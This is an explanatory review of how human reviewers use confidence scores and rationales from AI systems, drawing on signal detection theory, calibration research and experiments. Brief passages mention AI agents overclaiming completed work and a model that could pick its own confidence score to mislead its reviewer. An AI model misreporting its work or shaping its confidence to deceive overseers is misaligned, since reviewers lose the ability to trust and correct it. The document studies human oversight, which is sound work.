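# How Human Reviewers Respond to Uncertainty Displays on AI Rationales

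## Reviewers, rationales and the case for showing uncertainty

Many organisations that use artificial intelligence (AI) for consequential work have a person, the reviewer, check the system's output before it is used. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes this human oversight as a safety layer and traces part of the demand for it to Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which requires people to oversee high-risk systems. The reviewer can accept the output, correct it, reject it or escalate it to someone with more time, expertise or authority.

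Reviewers often see a rationale or an uncertainty display along with an AI system's answer. A rationale is the reasons the system gives for its answer or action, including any written step-by-step reasoning. An uncertainty display indicates how likely the answer, or some part of it, is to be wrong. It can be a coloured word, a hedge such as "I'm not sure", or a confidence score, which is a number or a level such as high, medium or low. Designers add these displays hoping that reviewers will check most carefully where the system is least reliable, but reviewers may instead check less, and in the wrong places.

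### One claim on a reviewer's screen

Suppose an insurer uses a language model to assess claims for water damage, and the model recommends refusing one. Its rationale has four steps: the plumber's report describes corrosion on a pipe joint, such corrosion takes months to develop, the policy excludes gradual leaks, and so the exclusion applies. A confidence score of 85% appears next to the recommendation.

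The reviewer has forty more claims to get through that day. She can check the rationale against the plumber's report and the policy, or take it as it stands. If everything seems in order, she accepts the answer. If the model has misread the exclusion, say by missing that it does not cover pipes inside walls, she corrects the answer. If the policy wording is ambiguous, she escalates the claim to a senior adjuster.

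Researchers have built displays of this kind. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) describes one version with a single score for the whole response and another in which the model, when prompted, gives a percentage of uncertainty for its central claim and each sub-argument. With the second version, the insurance reviewer might see 5% beside the corrosion step and 45% beside the exclusion step, and would know which document to open first. Gaube and colleagues describe a similar hospital example, in which a tool marks suspect regions on a head scan and gives a probability of bleeding, and a radiologist decides whether to override it.

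### Trust, reliance and automation bias

Much of the vocabulary for what happens next comes from research on autopilots, ships and factories. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is behaviour, meaning what the person does with the system's output. The review places both in a sequence borrowed from social psychology, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Circumstances often prevent that last step. An operator may trust a system but lack the time to switch it on, and the insurance reviewer may doubt a recommendation but accept it because forty more claims are waiting.

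Reviewers can over-rely on AI by accepting output that is wrong, or under-rely on it by rejecting output that is right. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) called over-reliance on automation "misuse" and neglect of it "disuse", and named false alarms as a common cause of disuse. Lee and See illustrate misuse with the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, who relied on a faulty navigation system while the ship went off course for 24 hours and then ran aground. They illustrate disuse with paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers.

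Some researchers use a narrower definition. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) counts over-reliance only when a person starts with the right answer, sees wrong advice and switches. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) applied a similar measure to teams that answered questions with AI help. The AI misled them in 1.7% of the cases where they had been right at first, and they passed up 3.9% of the chances to gain from correct advice. That measure suits people who answer before seeing the advice. The insurance reviewer sees the model's answer as soon as she opens the file, so she has no first answer to compare it with, and the wider definition fits her better.

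Automation bias is the tendency to let an automated aid replace one's own search for information, which leads to missed problems and wrong actions. It concerns how a reviewer checks, while over-reliance is an outcome that occurs only when the model is wrong. A reviewer who never opens the plumber's report because she sees 85% on the screen shows automation bias even if the model is right.

### Review as signal detection

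Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, argue that oversight depends on detecting errors reliably, and they propose signal detection theory as the way to study it. Psychologists first used the theory for perception, for instance to measure how well listeners pick out a tone from noise. In review, the signal is a flaw in the rationale, and there are four possible outcomes. A hit is a flawed rationale that the reviewer flags, and a miss is a flawed one that she accepts. A false alarm is a sound rationale that she flags. Accepting a sound rationale is, confusingly, called a "correct rejection", because she has rightly rejected the idea that a flaw is present.

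Over-reliance therefore shows up as misses, where reviewers fail to notice errors in flawed output, and under-reliance as false alarms, where they needlessly doubt sound output. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) scored people who reviewed AI-written plans and drafts on both measures.

The four counts depend on both the reviewer's sensitivity and her response criterion. Sensitivity is how well she can tell flawed from sound, and the response criterion is how much evidence of trouble she wants before she objects. Heeger, in *Signal Detection Theory*, explains the difference with two equally trained doctors who read the same scan but make different mistakes. One fears missing a tumour and calls for a biopsy on slight evidence, while the other fears needless surgery and waits for more.

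Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the standard formulas. With H for the hit rate, F for the false-alarm rate, and z for the function that turns a proportion into a distance on the normal curve:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here d′ measures sensitivity, and a value of zero means that the reviewer cannot tell flawed from sound at all. The criterion is c: positive for a reviewer who is slow to object, negative for one who objects readily. (The formulas treat d′ as independent of the criterion only if the evidence follows two normal curves of equal spread, which real review may not satisfy.)

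Suppose 20 of 100 rationales are flawed. Reviewer A catches 10 of them and wrongly flags 8 of the 80 sound ones. Reviewer B catches 14 and wrongly flags 18. Both are equally good at telling flawed rationales from sound ones, with a d′ of 1.28. B catches more flaws because B flags rationales more readily, with a c of 0.12 compared with 0.64 for A.

The distinction between sensitivity and criterion matters because the remedies differ. Stanislaw and Todorov mention factory inspectors who find fewer faulty items as a shift wears on. This is usually because their criterion drifts, and managers who treated it as a loss of sensitivity would choose remedies that do not work. Extra information on a screen can also shift the criterion without changing sensitivity. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found this effect in language models acting as overseers. When shown traces of how other work was produced, they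 detected errors just as well as before but became more willing to reject work, and the additional rejections were of correct work. The study had no human participants, so the result is at most a hint about human reviewers.

Where should the criterion sit? *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the textbook answer for people who check AI-assisted work. The reviewer should object when the evidence in front of her is at least β* times as likely to come from a flawed item as from a sound one, where

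β* = (share sound ÷ share flawed) × (value of a correct rejection + cost of a false alarm) ÷ (value of a hit + cost of a miss)

With 80 sound rationales and 20 flawed ones, the first factor is 4. If the stakes are equal, the reviewer should object only when the evidence is at least four times as likely to come from a flawed rationale as from a sound one. If hits and misses weigh four times as much as the other two outcomes, the threshold drops to 1. In these terms, a reviewer who over-relies on the AI requires more evidence of a flaw than the stakes justify before she objects, and a reflexively suspicious reviewer requires too little.

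### The argument for displays, in five premises

The case for uncertainty displays is that reviewers cannot examine every claim, scan or code change closely, so flagging the doubtful ones should help them use their time better. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) makes this argument for confidence estimates, which it says should help people decide when to trust, verify or override a model. It also warns that poorly calibrated scores can produce overconfidence or excessive caution. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) lists confidence scores among the aids that researchers have proposed for overseers, and notes that the benefits of such aids seem inconsistent.

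The inconsistency is less surprising once the argument is written out in full. A display improves the detection of errors in the intended way only if all of the following hold:

1. The score separates right answers from wrong ones.
2. The reviewer reads the score as its designers intended.
3. The reviewer moves effort to the low-score items without neglecting the rest too much.
4. The extra effort finds errors.
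5. The reviewer acts on the errors found.

The following sections test these empirical claims against experiments from aviation, alarm design, explainable AI and the review of language models and agents.

The first premise concerns the system alone. It requires discrimination, meaning that the wrong answers receive low scores. Calibration is a different property, which is how closely stated confidence matches the observed share of correct answers.

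The second premise involves the reader. The 85% is meant as the chance that the recommendation is right, but the insurance reviewer may take it to mean that the claimant's case is weak or that a court would probably side with the insurer. Even if she reads it correctly, she may find it reassuring, although it implies that about one recommendation in seven is wrong.

The third premise is in some tension with itself, because time spent on doubtful items has to be taken from other items. A reassuring sign may also quickly make people less vigilant. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 programmers supervise a coding agent whose work sometimes contained a planted defect that the automatic checks missed. Participants fixed 12 of 24 such defects when they came straight after a task on which the checks had visibly failed, but 1 of 11 when one trouble-free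 task came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so the size of the drop deserves little weight.

The same experiment bears directly on the fourth and fifth premises, although it tested no uncertainty display. Dissanayake and colleagues followed 71 encounters with a hidden defect and recorded where each one ended. Participants did some checking beyond the compulsory automatic test in 65 encounters, but checked for a risk specific to the task in only 40. Much of the other checking consisted of rerunning a supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code. Participants produced evidence that exposed the defect in 35 encounters, recognised what it meant in 30, and repaired the code in 26. Two more repairs came by other routes, for a total of 28. One planted defect made a billing function ignore refunds. Testing a cancelled charge, a reasonable thing to try, would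 have revealed nothing, whereas testing a charge and an equal refund would have exposed the error.

Most of the loss came from reviewers who did check, but checked the wrong thing. A low score on the whole answer can prompt a programmer to check, but she can't learn from it that she should test a refund. This is a reason to doubt that extra effort leads reviewers to find more errors at any fixed rate.

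On the last premise, Gaube and colleagues list what a reviewer needs in order to intervene, including authority, skill, willingness and an intervention that is feasible at acceptable cost. They also point out that productivity targets can reward quick acceptance. An insurance reviewer who spots the misread exclusion may still let the refusal stand if their manager counts closed files.

### How the same behaviour can help or harm

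A small calculation shows how much depends on the first premise. In the earlier example, 20 of the 100 rationales are flawed. Without a display, the reviewer catches half of the flawed ones, or 10. With a display, she concentrates on low scores and catches 70% of the flawed rationales with low scores and 20% of those with high scores.

If 14 of the 20 flaws have low scores, she catches 9.8 of those and 1.2 of the other six, for a total of 11, one more than with no display. If only 8 have low scores and she reviews in exactly the same way, she catches 5.6 of those and 2.4 of the other twelve, for a total of 8, two fewer than with no display.

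The break-even point is easy to find. If s is the share of flaws that carry low scores, the display helps when

0.7s + 0.2(1 − s) > 0.5

that is, when s is above 0.6, or more than 12 flaws of the 20. A score that puts 11 of 20 flaws in the low group may look respectable in a technical evaluation, and it would leave this reviewer slightly worse off.

How much the reviewer neglects high-score items matters as much as the quality of the score. Suppose she catches 40% of the flaws in those items instead of 20%. The break-even share then drops to one third, and even the poor score, with 8 flaws in the low group, yields 10.4 catches. But she may not be able to do this, since the 70% presumably depends on time taken from the high-score items. For the same reason, a designer can't fix the display by giving everything a low score. All 20 flaws would then be in the low group, but the reviewer would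 again be spreading her attention over 100 rationales.

Neglecting high-score rationales is not always laziness. Suppose 30 rationales carry low scores and 14 of those are flawed. Sound items then outnumber flawed ones by about 1.1 to 1 in the low group and by 10.7 to 1 in the high group. With equal stakes, the formula for β* implies that the reviewer should object to a low-score item on slight evidence but require strong evidence before objecting to a high-score one. If only 8 of the 30 are flawed, the ratios are 2.8 and 4.8, and the two groups deserve much more similar treatment. The screen looks the same in both cases, so the reviewer can't tell which case she is in unless she learns from outcomes.

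The calculation counts only the flawed rationales that a reviewer correctly flags. A reviewer who grows suspicious of low scores will probably also flag more of the sound rationales that received them, and a full account has to count those errors against her.

### Why trust, agreement and accuracy are poor substitutes

Counting hits and false alarms requires knowing which items are flawed, which takes a lot of work to establish, so researchers often measure something easier. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, searched for studies that objectively measured whether people relied on AI when it was right and rejected it when it was wrong. They kept 22 of 729 search results.

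Trust ratings are the easiest measure to collect, and they carry some information. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that people's assessments of their advisors mostly tracked how much they relied on them. But general reliance is different from detecting particular errors, and a display could raise trust without helping anyone find a flaw. People's confidence in their own checking is no better as a measure. In the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants who had missed a hidden defect rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of 43 cases. Time spent was more informative, averaging 10.8 minutes for defects they resolved and 5.8 for those they missed.

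Agreement with the AI and final accuracy have a different weakness as measures, which appears when reviewers A and B are compared with a third, C, who accepts everything. The figures assume that each caught flaw leads to a right answer and each false alarm turns a right answer into a wrong one.

| Reviewer | Flaws caught (of 20) | Sound items flagged (of 80) | d′ | Agreement with the AI | Final accuracy |
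|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 8 | 1.28 | 82% | 82% |
| B | 14 | 18 | 1.28 | 68% | 76% |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 80% |

C beats B on final accuracy, although C has caught no flaws and B has caught most of them. Agreement is no better a guide, since someone who flagged 18 rationales at random would match A's 82% agreement and catch three or four flaws. This problem grows as the AI improves. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) uses signal detection theory to model how people take advice, and shows that when the AI is more accurate than the person, a general tendency to accept its advice improves the joint result. An experiment could therefore report that a display raised accuracy when it had only made people more compliant.

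Accuracy can also hide flaws in the rationale. The insurer's model may misread an exclusion but still decide a claim correctly because the exclusion didn't affect it. The case counts as a success, though the same misreading may decide the next claim. To find out whether a display helps, experimenters need flaws with known locations in both low-score and high-score items, and they need to count hits and false alarms separately for each group. They also need a fair number of flaws, because with only three in a session, a reviewer can easily catch all or none, which makes d′ infinite or undefined unless the analyst applies a correction.

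## What a confidence score measures and what happens when it is wrong

The 85% on the insurance reviewer's screen could have come from at least four different calculations. They can give quite different numbers for the same recommendation, and none of them directly measures whether the recommendation is right.

### Four ways to produce a score

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before writing each token, it computes a raw number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. Developers can use these probabilities as scores. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* scores a word's uncertainty by averaging the logarithms of its tokens' probabilities, turning the average back into a probability and subtracting that from 1. If the model writes "exclusion" as two tokens with probabilities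 of 0.50 and 0.98, the averaged probability is 0.70 and the uncertainty is 30%.

That number measures the model's confidence in its wording. If a model splits its probability between "corrosion" and "rust", each word gets a middling score, even though either would make the step true. A model can also give a word in a false sentence a probability near 100%. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) examined 554 placements that GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, made in a collaborative task. The token probabilities averaged 97%, but only 53% of the placements were right.

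Developers can also ask the model for a percentage. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models for an answer from A to D and a number from 0 to 100. This works even with commercial models whose providers withhold token probabilities, but the percentage is generated text and may partly reflect the prompt's wording. *CALIBER* (2026) points out that a percentage given before the reasoning can be based only on the question, while one given afterwards can also be based on the reasoning and the answer.

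A third method is to run the model on the same claim several times and count how often it gives each answer. If eight of ten runs recommend refusal, the score is 80%. With longer answers, someone has to decide which ones mean the same thing. Agreement shows that the model would probably give the same answer again. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 judge whether each of 774 reports by AI agents had admitted that the work was incomplete, and repeated each judgment until there were eight. All eight verdicts agreed for 705 reports, which the study rightly presents as evidence that the verdicts are reproducible. If the insurer's model misreads the exclusion in the same way every time, all ten runs will recommend refusal and the score will be 100% despite the error.

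The fourth method suits a model that chooses from a fixed list of verdicts. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) used it for fact-checking, where the verdicts were true, false and not enough information. It computes the entropy of the probabilities, which measures how spread out they are:

u = −Σ P(y) log P(y)

Suppose the insurer's model can refuse a claim, pay it or ask for more documents. If the probabilities of these verdicts are 0.6, 0.4 and 0, the entropy is 0.67. If they are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, the entropy is 0.95, although the probability of "refuse" is the same. The maximum for three verdicts is 1.10.

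Entropy can be high for different reasons. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) calculates it for panels of AI judges after averaging their probabilities, so two judges who confidently contradict each other get the same entropy as two who are both undecided. Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, separates disagreement among experts from the AI judge's own uncertainty, which is the only part that more expert labels can remove. In a test on 3,113 sentence pairs that 100 people had each labelled, collecting extra labels where entropy was highest reduced error by 8.2 units, compared with 15.0 when the same number were collected where the judge's own estimated uncertainty was greatest. A much simpler rule, which collected labels for the items that had the fewest, reduced error by 14.3, so the elaborate method may not be necessary. In claims review, if adjusters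 have always disagreed about a policy clause, claims that involve it will have high entropy however well the model has read the file.

### Confidence in the answer, in a step or in the account

A score can refer to whether the recommendation is correct, whether one step of the rationale is correct, or whether the rationale accurately describes how the model reached its answer. If each of the four steps in the water-damage rationale had an independent 95% chance of being right, the chance that all four were right would be 81%. The refusal could still be correct if one step were wrong, because another exclusion might apply. It could also be wrong even if every step were true, if the rationale omits that the pipe was inside a wall.

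Scores for different parts of a response may also come from different methods. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, the word scores came from token probabilities and the others from prompting. The researchers removed obvious conflicts between the scores by hand. An insurer that processes thousands of claims would be unlikely to review responses this way.

None of the four methods measures whether the rationale is a true account. The model might in effect have settled on refusal because of the size of the claim and produced the argument about corrosion afterwards. Each step could be true and deserve its 95%. (A model with a reason to mislead its reviewer raises the further problem that it may choose its own score.)

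*The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) tests models that answer questions about images to see whether their stated confidence depends on their reasoning at all. It compares the confidence that follows a good line of reasoning with the confidence that follows a damaged version of it. If confidence is no lower after the damaged version, it doesn't depend on the reasoning. The study reports this independence, which its subtitle calls "trajectory-independence". A reviewer who sees 85% beside a rationale may therefore be wrong to take it as a sign that the reasoning is sound.

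### Calibration and discrimination

The usual measure of calibration, the match between stated confidence and the observed share of correct answers, is expected calibration error, or ECE. Researchers sort the answers into bins by score, often ten of equal width, and average the gaps between confidence and accuracy:

ECE = Σ (n_b ÷ N) × |mean confidence in bin b − accuracy in bin b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total.

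The usual measure of discrimination is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 means the scores distinguish right answers from wrong ones no better than chance, and 1 means they separate them perfectly.

Suppose two systems rate the same 100 reasoning steps, of which 80 are right. One gives every step 80% confidence. The other gives 99% to every right step and 95% to every wrong one. The table also includes the Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where a right step counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. A lower score is better.

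| Scores | ECE (ten bins) | Brier score | AUROC | Errors among the 20 lowest-scored steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% on every step | 0 | 0.160 | 0.5 | about 4, as in a random pick |
| 99% on right steps, 95% on wrong ones | 0.182 | 0.181 | 1 | 20 |

The first system is perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding what to check. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) also points out that this can happen. The second system is badly overconfident, yet a reviewer who opened only the steps marked 95% would find every error. The first system still scores better on both ECE and the Brier score.

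The second system is also easy to repair through recalibration. Using a sample of steps whose correctness they know, developers can fit a curve that converts each raw score into the accuracy observed at that score, so 95% becomes something near zero. Recalibration can't help the first system, which has only one score. In the GPT-4.1 experiment, rescaling the token probabilities made them much better calibrated on average, cutting the ECE from 0.442 to 0.157. It did not make them better at identifying mistakes, as the AUROC went from 0.644 to 0.623.

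AUROC also lets us quantify the first premise of the argument for displays. In the earlier example with 20 flawed rationales among 100, the display helped only if more than 12 of the flaws had low scores. Suppose that the scores of flawed and sound rationales follow two normal curves of equal spread, and that the display marks the 30 lowest scores as low. The display then breaks even at an AUROC of about 0.76. The good score in that example, which put 14 flaws in the low group, corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.83, and the poor score, which put 8 there, corresponds to about 0.60. If a reviewer still caught 40% of the flaws among the high-score items, the display would help at any AUROC above 0.53.

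### How well current models do on both

Most calibration measurements still show overconfidence. Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, a leaderboard for 2,500 very hard questions, lists a calibration error based on each model's stated confidence. The first models listed had calibration errors above 80 points and accuracy below 10%. In late November 2026, the top entry had an accuracy of 54.8% and a calibration error of 39.

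This fall in error does not necessarily mean that models became much better at judging their own answers. A model that gave every answer 94% confidence would have had the same error of 39 at that accuracy. Much of the fall could have happened because models answered more questions correctly while their stated confidence stayed the same. The second entry is more encouraging, with an accuracy of 46.5% and an error of 20. The third has almost the same accuracy, 46.4%, but an error of 51.

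A more capable model isn't necessarily better calibrated. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) compared Gemini 3.1 Pro with a smaller open model on the same 300 questions, asking both for a confidence estimate at each step. Gemini was more accurate, but its calibration gap was about twice as large (0.248 versus 0.125). The smaller model was worst calibrated in the last quarter of a run, when it was overconfident and a monitor would be most likely to step in.

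ConfidenceBench also reports that its most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, was not the best calibrated. This comparison is weak evidence, because Gemini and the top-ranked model, Claude Opus 4.6, both had a Brier score of 0.103, and the Brier score depends on accuracy as well as calibration. The results across all 15 models are more informative. Five did worse than the 0.1875 that a model would get by guessing at random and stating its true 25% chance of being right. One human volunteer, with internet access and a minute per question, scored 0.105.

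Fewer studies measure discrimination. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose open conjectures in geometry that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of resolving, and then attempt them. On the 87 that remained after checks, its average forecast was 62%, but it solved only nine (10%). It did better on the problems it rated highest, solving 4 of the 17 to which it had given at least 75% and 5 of the other 70, so someone with time for only a few would have done well to start with those. Nine successes are too few to measure this difference precisely, and a forecast made before the work starts differs from a score on a finished answer.

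*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) found a similar gap between ranking and level in a small model that predicts news events. When the model stated 93% confidence, it was right 70% of the time. The researchers then trained a probe, a simple program that uses the model's internal activity to estimate whether each prediction was right. The probe's estimates were much better calibrated than the stated percentages but ranked the predictions no better. On a set of questions from Al Jazeera, the AUROC of the stated percentages fell to 0.587.

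*Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026) gives the closest real parallel to the system with 99% and 95%. On diagnostic cases, Microsoft-Decision-1 was markedly overconfident, but it separated right answers from wrong ones better than the other systems in this table.

| System and task | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra, forecasts on open conjectures | 0.513 | 0.714 |
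| Microsoft-Decision-1, rheumatology cases | 0.331 | 0.811 |
| GPT-4.1, stated confidence in its placements | 0.152 | 0.648 |
| Small forecasting model, stated confidence | 0.093 | about 0.76 |

The tasks differ too much to rank the systems, but most of the AUROC values are at or below 0.76, the break-even point for the reviewer who neglects high-score items.

The rheumatology study also shows a problem that grows as models improve. GPT-6 Luna made only four errors in each language on a set of Spanish and English examination questions, too few to measure discrimination. Its confidence scores were slightly too low. A rule that sent every answer scored below 90% to a human would have sent 37 Spanish answers, three of them wrong, and 45 English answers, four of them wrong. The rule would have caught seven of the eight errors, but about nine in ten of the answers sent for review would have been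 correct.

On some tasks, a model's stated confidence does not help predict whether it is right. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) found that, for long answers to scientific questions, models repeatedly gave the same few high percentages, which were unrelated to accuracy. Lail asked GPT-5.6 Terra, a recent OpenAI model, to predict the rolls of 500 three-sided dice from written descriptions. When the description contained no information, the model's stated confidence averaged 91 out of 100. When it said only that the die was weighted, the average fell to 0.4. The predictions were about equally far off in both cases. The model may have been confident that an even split was the right guess for an unknown die, rather than confident about the die itself. Sending the least confident predictions to an expert would have worked no better than choosing predictions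 at random.

### When the label points the wrong way

Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, tested how people respond when an AI's stated confidence doesn't match the correctness of its answers. They gave 184 participants 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers each. Participants answered each puzzle alone, then saw a suggestion labeled high, medium or low confidence, and could change their answer. The "AI" was a script that gave the right answer to 10 of the 20 puzzles. In a pilot, people working alone got about 26% right.

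Eight of the puzzles were "calibrated", meaning that the label showed high confidence in a right answer or low confidence in a wrong one. On seven "miscalibrated" puzzles these labels were reversed, and the remaining five had a medium label. Accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on the calibrated puzzles and by 2 points on the miscalibrated ones.

The researchers also measured two biases. Automation bias here means giving up a right answer for the AI's wrong one. Its odds were 0.14 on calibrated puzzles, or about one switch for every seven times participants kept their answer, and 0.46 on miscalibrated puzzles, or about one for every two. Conservatism bias means keeping a wrong answer when the AI has offered the right one. Its odds were 0.54 on calibrated puzzles and 6.29 on miscalibrated ones, so a low confidence label on good advice led people to reject it about six times for each time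 they took it.

The word "calibrated" is misleading here because calibration is a property of a set of scores, not of a single answer. Suppose a perfectly calibrated system marks 100 answers as low confidence, meaning each has a 30% chance of being right. Thirty will be right, and Fregosi and colleagues would count all thirty as miscalibrated. They varied whether the label separated right suggestions from wrong ones, which is discrimination. They also equate miscalibrated scores with "poor metacognitive sensitivity", the psychologists' term for weak discrimination.

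The odds of automation bias were 0.46 for both miscalibrated and high-confidence advice, and 0.14 for both calibrated and low-confidence advice. The odds in each pair had to match because automation bias can occur only when the advice is wrong, and the study counts wrong advice with a high-confidence label as miscalibrated. People tended to follow the label, which helped them when it was right.

Every suggestion carried a label, so the experiment can't show whether labels are better than no labels, or whether people would have gained more than 2 points on the miscalibrated puzzles with the suggestions alone. Everyone also saw the same puzzles in the same order with the same labels, so some of the difference between 20 points and 2 may come from the puzzles themselves. The researchers acknowledge this. Participants saw almost as many misleading labels as helpful ones, so they had little reason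 to trust the labels as much as they did.

### When scores are too high or too low throughout

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, studied calibration in the stricter sense by varying an AI's average confidence while keeping its accuracy at 70%. In the first of two experiments, 126 people decided whether photographs showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. They gave an answer, saw the AI's suggestion and its confidence as a percentage, and then gave a final answer. The percentages averaged 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group, and stayed within 15 points of that average. Each person judged ten practice photographs and then thirty more, all without feedback.

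Only 11 of the 42 people who worked with the overconfident AI recognised it as overconfident, and only 12 of the 42 who worked with the underconfident AI recognised it as underconfident. Most of the others thought the percentages were about right.

In the second experiment, the researchers told another 126 people at the start whether their AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated. They also gave feedback after each practice photograph and reported the AI's overall accuracy at the end of practice. About three quarters of those with a miscalibrated AI now described it correctly.

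| Average confidence | Told about calibration | Switched to a wrong AI answer | Did not switch to a right AI answer | Gain in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | No | 29.6% | 83.3% | 6.5 |
| 70% | No | 28.2% | 73.0% | 11.9 |
| 80% | No | 41.3% | 73.2% | 7.2 |
| 60% | Yes | 32.1% | 80.3% | 7.0 |
| 70% | Yes | 29.1% | 72.7% | 12.5 |
| 80% | Yes | 31.6% | 80.4% | 8.0 |

The fourth column seems to include people who had no need to switch because they already had the right answer, so the differences between groups matter more than the level. Without a warning, overconfidence increased over-reliance and underconfidence increased under-reliance. Both cut the gain in accuracy by roughly 40%.

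When warned, people using the overconfident AI switched to its wrong answers less often, but they also took fewer of its right ones. The change in their overall gain, from 7.2 to 8.0 points, could easily have been due to chance. People using the underconfident AI had been told, in effect, that it was more accurate than its confidence suggested. They should have relied on it more, but their behaviour hardly changed.

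Participants who saw the warning lost trust in the AI's answers as well as its percentages. Among those with the overconfident AI, trust in its predictions averaged 5.2 out of 7 without the warning and 4.4 with it, although the predictions were just as accurate. Li and colleagues suggest that people judge a computer as they would a colleague, and take misplaced confidence as a sign of poor work. Ideally, participants would have adjusted only the percentages. If an AI's scores run ten points too high, a stated 85% means 75%, which may still be a good reason to accept its answer.

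A simpler reason also limited what the warning could do, because it concerned the average score and gave no hint about which suggestions were wrong. The study also doesn't describe any link between the percentage on a photograph and whether that suggestion was right. Participants learned to be more suspicious in general (a shift in the response criterion, in signal detection terms), but they got no help in telling good suggestions from bad ones. Warned and unwarned participants were in separate experiments and were not randomly assigned between them. Within the second experiment, participants were randomly assigned to groups, and both miscalibrated groups again gained less than the well-calibrated group.

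### What better discrimination is worth

Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy* (a different work from the 2026 study of AI overseers with the same short title), varied discrimination directly. They call it metacognitive sensitivity. Their starting point is a person who knows what each score implies and follows the AI whenever its chance of being right is higher than her own. If the AI's accuracy is θ and hers is h, the chance that her final answer is right is

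h[θΦ(r) + (1 − θ)Φ(r + d)] + θ[1 − Φ(r)]

with r = [logit(h) − logit(θ)] ÷ d − d ÷ 2

Here d is the distance between the AI's scores for right and wrong answers, in standard deviations on a log-odds scale. Φ gives the area under the normal curve up to a point, and logit(x) is the logarithm of x ÷ (1 − x). The AUROC equals Φ(d ÷ √2). The first part of the formula covers cases where the AI's score is too low for her to accept its answer, so she relies on her own judgement. The second covers right AI answers that score high enough for her to accept.

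To test the idea, Li and Steyvers showed 110 people three-second animations of coloured dots and asked which colour was most common. Participants answered, saw the AI's choice and its confidence, and could then revise their answer. They did this 100 times, learning the correct answer after each round. Before seeing any advice, they were right about 55% of the time. The values in the "predicted" column come from the formula with h set to that figure.

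| AI accuracy | AUROC of its scores | Predicted final accuracy | Observed final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 66% | 67% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 71% | 69% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 76% | 73% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 82% | 78% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 77% | 78% |

People did better as discrimination improved, though a little less well than the formula allows. The AI in the last row was no more accurate than the participants, but it helped them more than three AIs that were right 66% of the time and had less informative scores. Both AIs with an AUROC of 0.99 produced complementarity on average, meaning that person and AI together did better than either alone.

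These are favourable conditions for a confidence score. Participants got feedback after every answer, so they could learn how often answers scored 60 or 90 were correct. An insurance reviewer may wait months to learn that a refusal was wrong, or may never find out. The formula also requires a person who can do better than guess, because someone who is only guessing does best by always following the AI, whatever its scores.

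The large gains came from scores far more informative than those researchers have measured in language models. When the scores had an AUROC of 0.76, which is closer to what current models achieve, final accuracy was 69%, compared with 67% when the scores carried no information. With only 21 to 23 people in each group, a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

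## Numbers, pictures and words as ways to express uncertainty

A score that separates right answers from wrong ones is still of little use if the reviewer misreads it. The insurer could show the same 15% chance of error as a number, a picture, a coloured light or a phrase such as "I'm fairly sure". These formats differ in how much information they give the reviewer and how much she has to work out herself.

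### Percentages, ranges and dots

A percentage is compact and lets the reviewer compare two claims exactly, but she has to know what it is a percentage of. A frequency states this directly: of 100 recommendations like this one, 15 turn out to be wrong. Gigerenzer and colleagues recommended frequencies in 2007 to help doctors and patients understand health statistics. The advantage is less clear for AI advice. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Based Decision Support Systems*, Markus, Borowski and Isenhardt (2026) review earlier experiments and call the evidence inconclusive.

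Ranges suit quantities. Suppose the insurer's model also estimates that the repair will cost £4,000, with a range from £2,500 to £6,500. The reviewer still doesn't know whether all amounts within that range are equally likely, or how often a bill falls outside it. Across three studies, *At Home on the Range?* (2015) found that people differ substantially in the distribution they imagine behind a range. Two reviewers could therefore see the same figures and disagree about the risk of a £6,000 bill.

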